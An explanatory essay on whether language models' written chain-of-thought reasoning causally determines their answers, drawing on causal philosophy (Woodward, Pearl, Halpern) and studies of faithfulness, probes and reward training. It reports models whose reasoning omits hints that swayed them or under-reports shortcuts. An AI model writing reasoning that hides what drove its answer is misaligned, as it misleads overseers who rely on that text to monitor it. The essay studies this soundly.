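# Can a language model be accurate while its written reasoning does no causal work?

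## Written reasoning and the question about it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating this loop produces both the answer and the sentences that lead up to it, with each token picked using probabilities computed from all the text before it.

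Many models write out some working between the question and the final answer. This text is written reasoning, which researchers also call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined it as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the output. In the paper's example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, and a model is asked how many apples there are now. Its direct answer, meaning an answer with no written reasoning, was 27. When the prompt included a different problem with its solution worked out in sentences, the model imitated the pattern. It calculated 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

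The gain depended on the problem. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models (the share of questions they answered correctly). On problems that take a single step, the same prompt helped very little or lowered accuracy. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) gives the two usual explanations for the gain. More tokens mean more computation, since the network runs again for each one, and written steps break a hard problem into easier ones. If extra computation were the full explanation, the content of the sentences might hardly matter, but if the steps divide up the problem, the text has to carry the intermediate results.

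A reasoning model writes out long reasoning without being prompted to think step by step, because its training has made this its normal way of responding. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its own by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. For each question, the training program drew 16 outputs from an experimental model, R1-Zero. It rewarded each output for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning and answer in their marked places. It then made outputs with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew much longer.

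The reward did not constrain the content of the reasoning. For the finished model, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, since R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. Neither reward depends on whether the model used its reasoning to reach the answer. Because the whole output shares one score, this kind of training can reinforce sentences that merely accompany a right answer as well as sentences that help produce it.

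### Two routes to one answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, wrote the process down in two lines. With *M* for the model, *x* for the question, *c* for the reasoning and *y* for the answer:

- *c* ~ *M*( · | *x* ): the model draws its reasoning from the question.
- *y* ~ *M*( · | *x*, *c* ): the model draws its answer from the question and the reasoning together.

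The question appears in both lines, so it can affect the answer in two ways, directly and through the reasoning.

A stronger model might answer 9 to the apples problem whether or not it writes anything first. When it does write "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9", the final 9 may come from those lines or from the question, which is still in the text for the network to use. The network could have worked out 9 while processing the question, or recovered it from something similar in its training data, and then written the same lines it would have written if its answer depended on them.

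Researchers can tell the routes apart by changing one input at a time. In the first test, the cafeteria in the question buys 7 apples, but the reasoning is still the text written for 6. If the answer changes to 10, the question has affected it directly. In the second test, the question is the original, but the reasoning is what the model would have written for 7. If the answer changes to 10 here, the effect came through the text. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats reasoning as a mediator in this sense, standing between a cause and its outcome. In that paper, a large direct effect means that the model relies more on the problem than on the steps, and a large indirect effect means the reverse.

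A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this order does not imply that the reasoning caused the answer. They call reasoning post-hoc when it is produced after the conclusion is already fixed, even if the model has not yet written the conclusion.

The same two routes also exist inside the reasoning. The model computes the 9 in "3 + 6 = 9" from the question as well as from the earlier line that ends in 3. It might therefore copy its final answer from the last line of the working, even though that line does not depend on the lines above it. So the answer can depend on the last sentence of the reasoning without depending on the first.

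### Two senses of predictive accuracy

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers are correct, not how the model produced them. Lanham and colleagues' model scored 96% on an easy set of school science questions both with and without written reasoning. That result is consistent with the reasoning having no effect on the answers, but also with the model using reasoning it didn't need. A difference in accuracy is not a much better guide to whether the model used its reasoning. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service examination, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answers more than on all but one of the other tasks. Reasoning can change many answers with little effect on accuracy if it corrects about as many as it makes wrong.

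The other sense concerns whether seeing a model's reasoning helps a reader predict its answer to the same question or a similar one. Researchers call this simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines it as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and uses it as a measure of usefulness.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put numbers on it for 18 models. They gave each model a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected its answer and its explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess how the first would answer a case that differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

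gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, and the conclusion held when the models' written reasoning replaced explanations meant for users. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women in the scenario swapped places.

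The result may not hold for other kinds of task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no gain from the explanations of two Qwen models, with five predictors of widely varying strength, and suggests that the difference in tasks may explain the different results.

Even a high gain would not show whether an explanation helped produce the answer, because the gain measures information, and text can contain information about a decision without having influenced it. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that follows the answer cannot have helped produce it, but it can still help a reader considerably in predicting what the model will do next.

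People cannot easily tell from reading a model's reasoning which sentences influenced which others. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people reasoning from two models and asked which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, change a given later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem about a runner, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", rather than the sentence containing the figure of 60 metres. The test does not show that readers would misjudge what the final answer rests on, because deleting a remark like that may only change the order in which the model sets things out.

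### Faithfulness and dependence

Most of the literature on written reasoning is about whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and later work has largely adopted this definition. They distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warned against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform with an explanation's help. As a counterexample, they imagined a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlighting than without it, although it reveals nothing about how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that any explanation would ever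 be perfectly faithful, and called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

An answer depends on the written reasoning if some change to the reasoning alone would change the answer. Dependence is narrower than faithfulness because it concerns one link in the process, not how well the text describes the whole of it. Barez, Wu and colleagues make the same distinction in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call reasoning "causal" if modifying or removing steps would alter the output, and say that faithful reasoning must also put the relevant internal steps into words.

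So an answer can depend on written reasoning that misdescribes how the model got there. In the apple problem, the model might retrieve the 3 from memory, falsely present it as the result of a subtraction, and then use the written 3 to reach 9.

Omission is more common in experiments. Zaman and Srivastava added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, then looked at cases where the model switched to that option but its reasoning did not mention the professor. When they gave the model this reasoning with the original question, without the professor, the favoured option still became more probable, so the reasoning carried the hint's influence without naming it. Their automatic judge caught only 31% of mentions, however, so some of these texts probably did name the professor. Barez and colleagues would call such reasoning unfaithful, because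 they require an explanation to disclose every relevant cause. Zaman and Srivastava call it incomplete, arguing that a short text has to leave things out. The two groups disagree about what "faithful" means, but under either definition the answer depended on the reasoning.

It is less clear whether faithfulness requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues include this dependence in their definition, which excludes from a good justification any step whose negation would leave the answer unchanged. Lanham and colleagues allow that post-hoc reasoning might still be faithful, and that seems right under Jacovi and Goldberg's wording. A model could subtract and add internally, settle on 9, and then accurately describe those steps, even though the description had no effect on the answer.

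### Where the disagreement lies

Researchers disagree about whether an accurate model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Barez and colleagues hold that such models often reach their answers through internal computation that does not depend on the written steps. Others hold that the reasoning determines the answer when a problem is too hard to solve without it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) defend a claim of this kind for multi-step arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that tampering with the reasoning can change how the model arrives at its answer, so tests that do this may not show what happens when nobody interferes.

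They differ on four points. The first is early answers. If a model gives the same final answer when its reasoning is cut off halfway, the second half may have had no effect on the answer. It may equally be that the problem was easy enough for half the reasoning to suffice, or that the cut made the model reach the answer in a way it otherwise would not have.

If a model reaches the right answer despite a mistake planted in its written reasoning, it may never have been using that reasoning. But it may also have read the mistake and corrected it, which is a way of using the text, or the mistake may have triggered a fallback that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs.

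A model's dependence on its written reasoning matters most to a reader if the answer is based on what the sentences mean, rather than on their exact phrasing or the extra computation that any added tokens would allow.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks tested. That could be a lasting effect of capability. It could also be because the tasks stayed the same while the models improved, so the larger models could directly answer problems that smaller ones had to work out. And if more capable models are better at detecting planted errors, tests that use such errors would show less dependence even where it had not changed in normal use.

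## What it takes for reasoning to control an answer

Each of these disputes is about when a changed or unchanged answer is evidence of a cause. Interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop, offers the criterion that a cause is a means of changing its effect. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation lets people work out what would have happened if things had been different. With the right law, a physicist can calculate how the electric field around a charged wire would change if the wire carried more charge or curved into a circle. The same law shows that the field doesn't depend on whether the wire is copper or iron.

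### The barometer and the storm

Woodward used the example of a barometer to distinguish causes from things that merely predict. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the barometer's reading and may also cause a storm. The reading drops before the storm and is a good guide to it, but moving the needle by hand will neither start a storm nor stop one.

The question may produce both the written reasoning and the answer, without the reasoning affecting the answer. Reasoning that ends in 9 would then be a good guide to the answer, even if changing the 9 in the text would leave the answer the same. To find out, researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer changes.

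Some ways of moving a needle prove nothing, however. An experimenter might watch the air pressure and set the dial to match, in which case the dial would still predict storms. Or a doctor might give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because they expected to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an article by Woodward, lists four conditions that exclude such cases. They apply to an intervention *I* on a variable *X*, carried out to learn whether *X* affects *Y*:

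- M1: *I* is the only cause of *X*, so *X* stops responding to its usual causes.
- M2: *I* does not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*.
- M3: nothing that causes *I* also affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
- M4: *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, except those on the path from *I* through *X* to *Y*.

Let *X* be the written reasoning and *Y* the answer. An experimenter meets M1 by pasting in a text that the model cannot revise before it answers. M2 is harder to meet, and whether an edit meets it depends on what *X* is. If *X* is the whole text, every edit acts through *X*. If *X* is only one number in the text, such as the number of apples left after lunch, an edit that changes it might also make the text shorter or clumsier, and the change in length or style could affect the answer.

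M3 concerns how the experimenter chooses the edits. Someone who plants errors mostly in the reasoning for easy problems, which the model could answer directly, will see few answers change and may wrongly conclude that the model never uses its reasoning. Choosing the problems at random avoids this. M4 requires the same question, model and settings throughout. To get an answer from unfinished reasoning, an experimenter may have to add an instruction to answer at once. Because that instruction also affects the answer, the comparison run with complete reasoning needs it too. Researchers dispute whether edited text meets these conditions in real models.

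Critics have long objected that accounts of this kind are circular, because intervening on *X* means causing *X* to change, and all four conditions use the word "cause" or an equivalent. Woodward accepts that the account therefore cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, but denies that the circularity is vicious. An experimenter checking the conditions must know how *X* came to change and what else affects *Y*, but need not know whether *X* affects *Y*. For instance, M2 requires that any effect on *Y* go through *X*, but does not require that there be an effect. Similarly, an experimenter can know who wrote the altered reasoning, and that the question is the same, before finding out whether the model will use the text.

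The interventionist account is substantive, because it conflicts with other theories of causation. Some theories require a continuous physical process that carries energy or momentum from cause to effect, so they imply that a gardener's failure to water a plant cannot cause its death, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out. The interventionist account counts the failure as a cause, because watering the plant would have kept it alive.

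Woodward's reply is convincing, but it means that every test of one causal claim takes others for granted. An experiment that edits written reasoning assumes that the edit changed what the experimenter meant to change and nothing else, so anyone who doubts the result can question that assumption.

### The effect of replacing the reasoning

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes seeing a value from setting it. The probability of a storm given a low barometer reading, P(storm | low), is high. The probability when somebody has set the reading low, P(storm | do(low)), is the ordinary probability of a storm. In Pearl's models, an equation determines each variable from its causes. The operation do(*X* = *x*) replaces the equation for *X* with the fixed value *x* and leaves the other equations unchanged.

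Write *q* for the question, *r* for the model's own reasoning, *r′* for the replacement, and *a′* for the answer that the replacement implies. The effect of the replacement on that answer is

P(*a′* | *q*, do(*r′*)) − P(*a′* | *q*, do(*r*))

In the apples problem, *r* is "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9". Let *r′* be "23 − 20 = 4, 4 + 6 = 10", so *a′* is 10. If the model answers 10 with probability 0.01 after its own reasoning and 0.80 after the replacement, the effect is 0.79, and the text has considerable control over the answer. If the replacement makes the model answer 12 rather than 10, the answer depends on the reasoning without being controlled by it.

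The subtraction matters because a model might tend to answer 10 regardless of the text, and the first term alone would count that tendency as an effect of the text. Holding the question fixed matters because the question, like the air pressure, is a common cause. It affects both the reasoning and the answer, so across different questions the two will vary together even if neither affects the other.

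A language model's answer probabilities depend only on the preceding text, so with the question fixed, a given piece of reasoning has the same effect whether the model wrote it or someone pasted it in. Even without editing, the random choice of tokens produces different reasoning on different runs of the same question. This resembles what Eberhardt and Scheines call a soft intervention, which adds outside variation to a cause without cutting it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of an experiment that adds random amounts to people's existing income. But ordinary runs include only reasoning the model would write on its own, so a step such as "23 − 20 = 4" may never appear.

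### The range over which control holds

A causal relation need not hold under every change. Woodward calls a relation invariant under a set of interventions if it still holds when they occur. An equation might predict how much taller a plant will grow with a little more water or fertiliser, yet fail if someone floods the plant or heats it to 1,000°C. It still explains the plant's height within the range where it holds. The statement "all the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it does not explain why those coins are dimes, because putting a penny in the pocket would not turn it into a dime.

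Suppose the apples model appears to answer by adding 6 to the number its written reasoning gives for the apples left after lunch. Changing that number from 3 to 4 should then produce 10, and changing it to 5 should produce 11. But if it were changed to 300, the model might ignore the text and answer 9. The reasoning would then control the answer for small errors but not for absurd ones, and an experimenter who had tried only one kind would describe the model wrongly. Similarly, an experimenter who rewords the sentences and sees no change in the answer can't conclude that the reasoning does no causal work, because changing the numbers might still change the answer.

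In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) describe Woodward's later theory, in which a relation between two variables is causal if it holds under even one intervention that changes both. They argue that a single such case reveals little about how a system works. In their example, a bank's system rejects Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have accepted him at $35,000. The system might ignore his salary until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on a business degree.

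An edit that changes one answer leaves similar gaps. An edit can also have an effect without changing any answer. For example, the probability of 9 might fall from 0.99 to 0.60 while 9 remains the most likely answer. Recording probabilities as well as answers would reveal such a drop.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical models, Idle, Reliant and Backup, each answer the same 1,000 questions. Their names describe what the experiments will show. For every question, an experimenter picks a wrong answer that the model didn't give and replaces the model's reasoning with text that leads to that answer. In a separate run, the experimenter deletes the reasoning and has the model answer directly.

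| Number of questions out of 1,000 | Idle | Reliant | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is correct | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| The reasoning states the model's final answer | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Replacement produces the wrong answer it implies | 20 | 850 | 850 |
| Deletion changes the answer | 20 | 550 | 30 |

If each model always picks its most probable token, the same text always leads to the same answer. The original reasoning then never produces the experimenter's chosen wrong answer, so the second term of the formula is zero. The average effect of replacement is 0.02 for Idle and 0.85 for the other two.

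The top two rows are not enough to tell whether a model's reasoning controls its answer. All three models are 90% accurate, and a reader who sees their reasoning can predict the final answer 98% of the time. A model that answers from the question and ignores its own text could produce those figures, and so could one that copies the last number it wrote. These two models would behave differently only if someone altered the text.

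The bottom two rows also measure different things. Deletion tests whether the model can reach the same answer without the text, and replacement tests whether changing the text can change the answer. Backup can reach its answer without the reasoning, but it usually gives a wrong answer when the reasoning points to one. An experimenter would group Backup with Idle after trying only deletion, and with Reliant after trying only replacement.

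Accuracy after deletion is misleading in the same way. Deletion changes only 30 of Backup's answers, so its accuracy without reasoning must be between 87% and 93%. Reliant's must be between 35% and 55%. Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning would therefore show a large benefit for Reliant and almost none for Backup, even though replacement text steers both models equally often.

### When a second route gives the same answer

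Backup's reasoning may or may not produce its answers in ordinary runs. It is difficult to tell because a second route from the question would give the same answer if the written reasoning were missing. Under the usual test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Redundancy can make this test fail in two ways.

One is overdetermination, in which both routes operate and either would have been enough. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a woman who goes to sunny Rome and also visits a tanning salon. She would have got a tan without the salon, but it would be odd to conclude that the salon had no part in it.

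The other is pre-emption, in which one route operates and stops the other from operating. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, although the bottle would have shattered without it.

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed testing for dependence while holding other parts of the situation fixed. If Billy does not throw, the outcome depends on Suzy. But the same test seems to make Billy a cause too, since the outcome depends on him if Suzy does not throw. They dealt with this by adding variables for whether each rock hits the bottle and by restricting what the test may change.

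Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the restriction simpler: the test may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. On this definition, an event *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: the event and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: for some set of other variables held at their actual values, changing *X* to another value would have prevented the outcome.
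- AC3: no smaller part of the event would meet the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because the bottle would still break without it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) keeps this approach and describes it as fixing whatever lies off the path from cause to effect.

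For Backup, the variable to hold fixed is whether the direct route is supplying the answer. If that route starts only when the text is missing, it is inactive in an ordinary run. If it is kept inactive and the reasoning is deleted, the model can no longer answer 9, so the reasoning was a cause. If the direct route is already supplying a 9 alongside the text, it is held at that value, and the model still answers 9 when the reasoning is deleted. On Halpern's definition, the reasoning is then only part of a cause, together with the direct route. On the earlier definition, and in Harding and colleagues' approach, each is a cause in its own right.

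Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one. For written reasoning, whether we call it a cause matters less than knowing which combinations of changes alter the answer. Geneticists test such combinations when they suspect that one gene takes over if another fails. They disable the backup gene and vary the main one, then disable the main gene and vary the backup.

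Doing the same to a language model means finding the direct route among its activations (the numbers it computes internally) and switching that route off. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe the basic technique, ablation, which disables chosen parts of a network to see what changes. They also give two reasons for caution. First, researchers have disabled many of the components that carry information between positions in a text and seen little effect, so the network contains backups. Second, information that a researcher can read from the activations may play no part in the model's behaviour. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. So finding a 9 in the activations before the model has written anything is evidence that the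 model has the answer early, but it doesn't show that the final answer comes from those activations.

Halpern and Pearl conclude from such cases that, to say which of two candidates was the cause, one needs a variable that differs according to which it was. In a murder trial, this might be the side on which the bullet entered. An ordinary answer of 9 is not such a variable, because both routes lead to 9. Replacing the reasoning text can make the routes lead to different answers, but they led to the same answer in the run the experimenter wanted to explain.

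### Total, direct and mediated effects

Part of the question's effect on the answer may be direct, and part may pass through the reasoning. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, notes that holding every intermediate variable constant isolates a direct effect, but that no similar procedure isolates an indirect one. His solution was to let the intermediate variable take the value it would have had if the cause had been different. A 2019 paper with the same main title sets out his formulas, which apply to the apples problem as follows.

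Let *q*₆ be the question in which the cafeteria buys 6 apples, and *q*₇ the one in which it buys 7. Let *r*₆ and *r*₇ be the reasoning the model would write for each. The outcome is the probability that the model answers 10.

- Total effect: P(10 | *q*₇, *r*₇) − P(10 | *q*₆, *r*₆)
- Natural direct effect: P(10 | *q*₇, *r*₆) − P(10 | *q*₆, *r*₆)
- Natural indirect effect: P(10 | *q*₆, *r*₇) − P(10 | *q*₆, *r*₆)

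Suppose Backup never answers 10 when the question and reasoning are both for 6 apples, but answers 10 with probability 0.98 when both are for 7. Changing only the question raises the probability to 0.05 (the direct effect), and changing only the reasoning raises it to 0.85 (the indirect effect). These effects add up to 0.90, which is 0.08 less than the total effect of 0.98. The remaining 0.08 appears only when the question and reasoning change together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

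Backup has a substantial direct route even though its direct effect is 0.05. Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter chooses the intermediate value. If the experimenter removes the reasoning entirely, Backup might answer 10 to *q*₇ with probability 0.95 and to *q*₆ with probability 0, which gives a controlled direct effect of 0.95. The model is the same, but the first value is lower because it was measured with text that contradicts the question and usually determines the answer.

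Effects can also cancel. A misleading remark in a question might push a model towards a wrong answer, and also prompt it to write a sentence dismissing the remark, which pushes it back. Removing the remark would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the remark had influenced it in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes the general case, in which *X* affects *Y* directly with strength *a*, and through *Z* with strength *b* × *c*. The total effect is *a* + *bc*, which is zero when *a* = −*bc*, but holding *Z* fixed reveals the direct effect.

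### The standby check

Some reasoning is a standby check, a verification step that can change the answer only if it finds an error. Suppose a model writes "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9", then adds "Check: 9 − 6 + 20 = 23, which matches." Deleting the check leaves the answer at 9. But if the model had written "23 − 20 = 4" and reached 10, the same check would have given 24 instead of 23, and the model might have gone back and corrected the mistake.

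Halpern discusses a similar case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the person to survive. The earlier definitions count the antidote as a cause because they allow the test to add the poison. Halpern's definition does not, because the poison was never there, although it does count the antidote and the assassin's restraint together as a cause. By the same reasoning, the check is not a cause of this particular 9.

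That verdict concerns a single event. Testing whether checking affects the model's answers in general takes a second intervention. The experimenter plants an error in the earlier working, then compares runs in which the model is allowed to check its work with runs in which it is not. The model has to write the check after the error is in place, because a line left over from before, ending in "which matches", would make the mistake look verified.

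Suppose that when its working contains an error, a model answers correctly 80% of the time if it can check the working and 20% if it can't. Checking then raises accuracy by 60 percentage points in those runs and has no effect in the rest. If 2% of ordinary runs contain such errors, removing every check would lower overall accuracy by 0.02 × 60, or 1.2 points. That is 12 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions, which an experimenter could easily mistake for noise. So anyone who claims that checks have no causal effect has to specify whether the claim covers runs with errors.

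### What a test of idleness should hold fixed

Philosophers call something an epiphenomenon if it accompanies a process without affecting it. In *Epiphenomenalism: The Do's and the Don'ts* (2007), Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober modeled their test for epiphenomena on an experiment by the biologist August Weismann, who cut the tails off mice for several generations and found that their offspring's tails were no shorter. Parents and offspring resemble each other because both get their traits from the same line of reproductive cells. Weismann changed the parents' bodies while leaving those cells alone, so the test could show whether the bodies themselves influenced the next generation.

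Shapiro and Sober's rule for testing a supposed cause is to vary it while holding fixed whatever causes both it and the effect. They warn against also holding fixed what the supposed cause consists of. They directed this warning at the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who had argued that mental states seem to add nothing to what the brain already causes. On the view Kim was examining, a person's mental state cannot differ unless something physical differs too. A test that changed the mental state while keeping the brain exactly as it was would therefore be impossible, so it could not show that mental states have no effects. Baltimore (2010) later took Kim's side on one of the principles involved, in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*.

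The question influences both the written reasoning and the answer, so a fair test keeps the question the same. It must also let the wording of the reasoning change, because an experimenter cannot change what a sentence means while keeping its wording and context identical.

The test also should not freeze the steps through which the text affects the answer. If a researcher changes a 3 to a 4 but restores all the activations that the original text produced, even Reliant will give its old answer. A less obvious version of this mistake involves editing only the text. Suppose an experimenter changes the first line of the working to "23 − 20 = 4" and leaves "3 + 6 = 9" beneath it. If the model still answers 9, the first line may have no effect, or its effect may normally pass through the second line, which the experimenter has held fixed. To measure the first line's total effect, the experimenter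 has to let the model rewrite everything after it.

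## The view that accurate models often answer independently of their reasoning

Barez and colleagues make the broadest case that a model's written steps often contribute little to its answer. They accept that writing out steps can raise accuracy and that the text can be useful to readers. But they object to treating the text as a record of how the model reached its answer, and they estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought did so.

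They argue that a network reaches an answer by several routes at once and writes down at most one of them. They cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network did something like looking up the sum of two numbers near 36 and 60, while other parts calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying. A model asked for the square root of 144 might likewise both recall that 12 × 12 = 144 and run a procedure for finding roots. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, it can still answer 12.

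Models also make mistakes in their reasoning and correct them without saying so. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 when it should be 13, but later adds 13 to the other two sides, so the 13 can't have come from the incorrect line.

These examples show that a model can reach its answer without a particular written line. They don't show whether the line influences the answer when it is present, or whether the answer depends on other lines, such as the one with the 13. Supporters of the view therefore also cite how models are trained and what researchers find inside the models.

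### The argument from training

The argument starts from the point that rewards for correct answers do not constrain the content of the reasoning, as DeepSeek-R1's training illustrated. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that such rewards favour text that helps to produce correct answers, whether or not it is a valid derivation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while its reasoning under-reports the shortcuts the model takes.

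Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a more general problem, mainly in a pair of networks from Anthropic. The first network turns a model's activations into an English description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description. The description has to identify the activations, but it can do that and still be wrong about what they do. Šekrst and Geld argue that written reasoning has the same weakness, because it is judged in training by the answer. They compare it to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Its correct answers did not show that it was responding to the questioner's posture. People learned this only when it failed with questioners who did not know the answer.

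The argument from training shows only that a model could answer accurately without using its written reasoning, because the same training also rewards using the reasoning wherever it helps. So we should expect models to ignore their reasoning on tasks they can learn to do directly, and to rely on it for other tasks.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about three billion parameters, on 40 puzzle tasks and rewarded only the answers. Before and after training, they cut the reasoning short at each token and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. Training raised accuracy, but the average effect of cutting fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero.

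They then trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where cutting the reasoning had little effect and a second model could not work out the answer from the text, direct training did as well as training with reasoning or slightly better, by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning did 18 points better.

So a model can become more accurate without relying more on its reasoning, but the same experiments suggest that this is not inevitable. For eight puzzles on which the reasoning had almost no effect, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations from a stronger model, with the answers left out. After the usual reward training, their measure of the reasoning's effect was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy was also higher. Barez and colleagues suspect that because networks compute in parallel, there is a lasting limit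 on how well text can describe their computation, but even if so, that need not limit how much the answer depends on the text.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning exists

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes anything, researchers might be able to find that answer in its activations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula fitted to examples to predict something about a model's behaviour from its activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built probes for five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters each.

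The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds. They had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a statement fitted a set of clues about the order of three things. For each model and task, the method was as follows:

1. Give the model 500 questions, each ending with "Let's think step by step:", and record its activations at the colon, before it writes any reasoning.
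2. Let it write its reasoning and answer, then sort the recorded activations by whether the answer was yes or no.
3. Average the activations in each group and subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average. The result, *w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no), is a direction that leads from a typical "no" to a typical "yes".
4. Record the activations at the colon for 500 new questions, and score each by how closely it points in the direction *w*.

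A good probe gives higher scores to questions the model later answers "yes" than to those it answers "no". The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, which is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one.

Cox and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy with and without reasoning. Then, on 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, they replaced its reasoning, first with an ellipsis and then with a misleading version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges in this table cover the five models.

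| Task | Average accuracy gain from reasoning (percentage points) | Probe score | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9.4 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Ordering | 9.7 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, and reasoning barely improved accuracy. On the ordering task, where reasoning helped most, the probes were least accurate. This fits the idea that on easy questions the answer is determined before the model writes its reasoning, while on hard ones the model works out more of the answer in the text.

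However, a probe may decode an answer that the model doesn't use, as Millière and Buckner's pond example illustrates. After reading about an iPhone at Iwo Jima, a network will have activations that reflect both the phone and the battle. A probe might predict "yes" from these even if the network had not yet connected the two. *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether a model's final answer will be correct, warns that even a direction the model uses may not be the best one for changing its behaviour. Researchers have to alter a direction to find out whether it affects what the model does.

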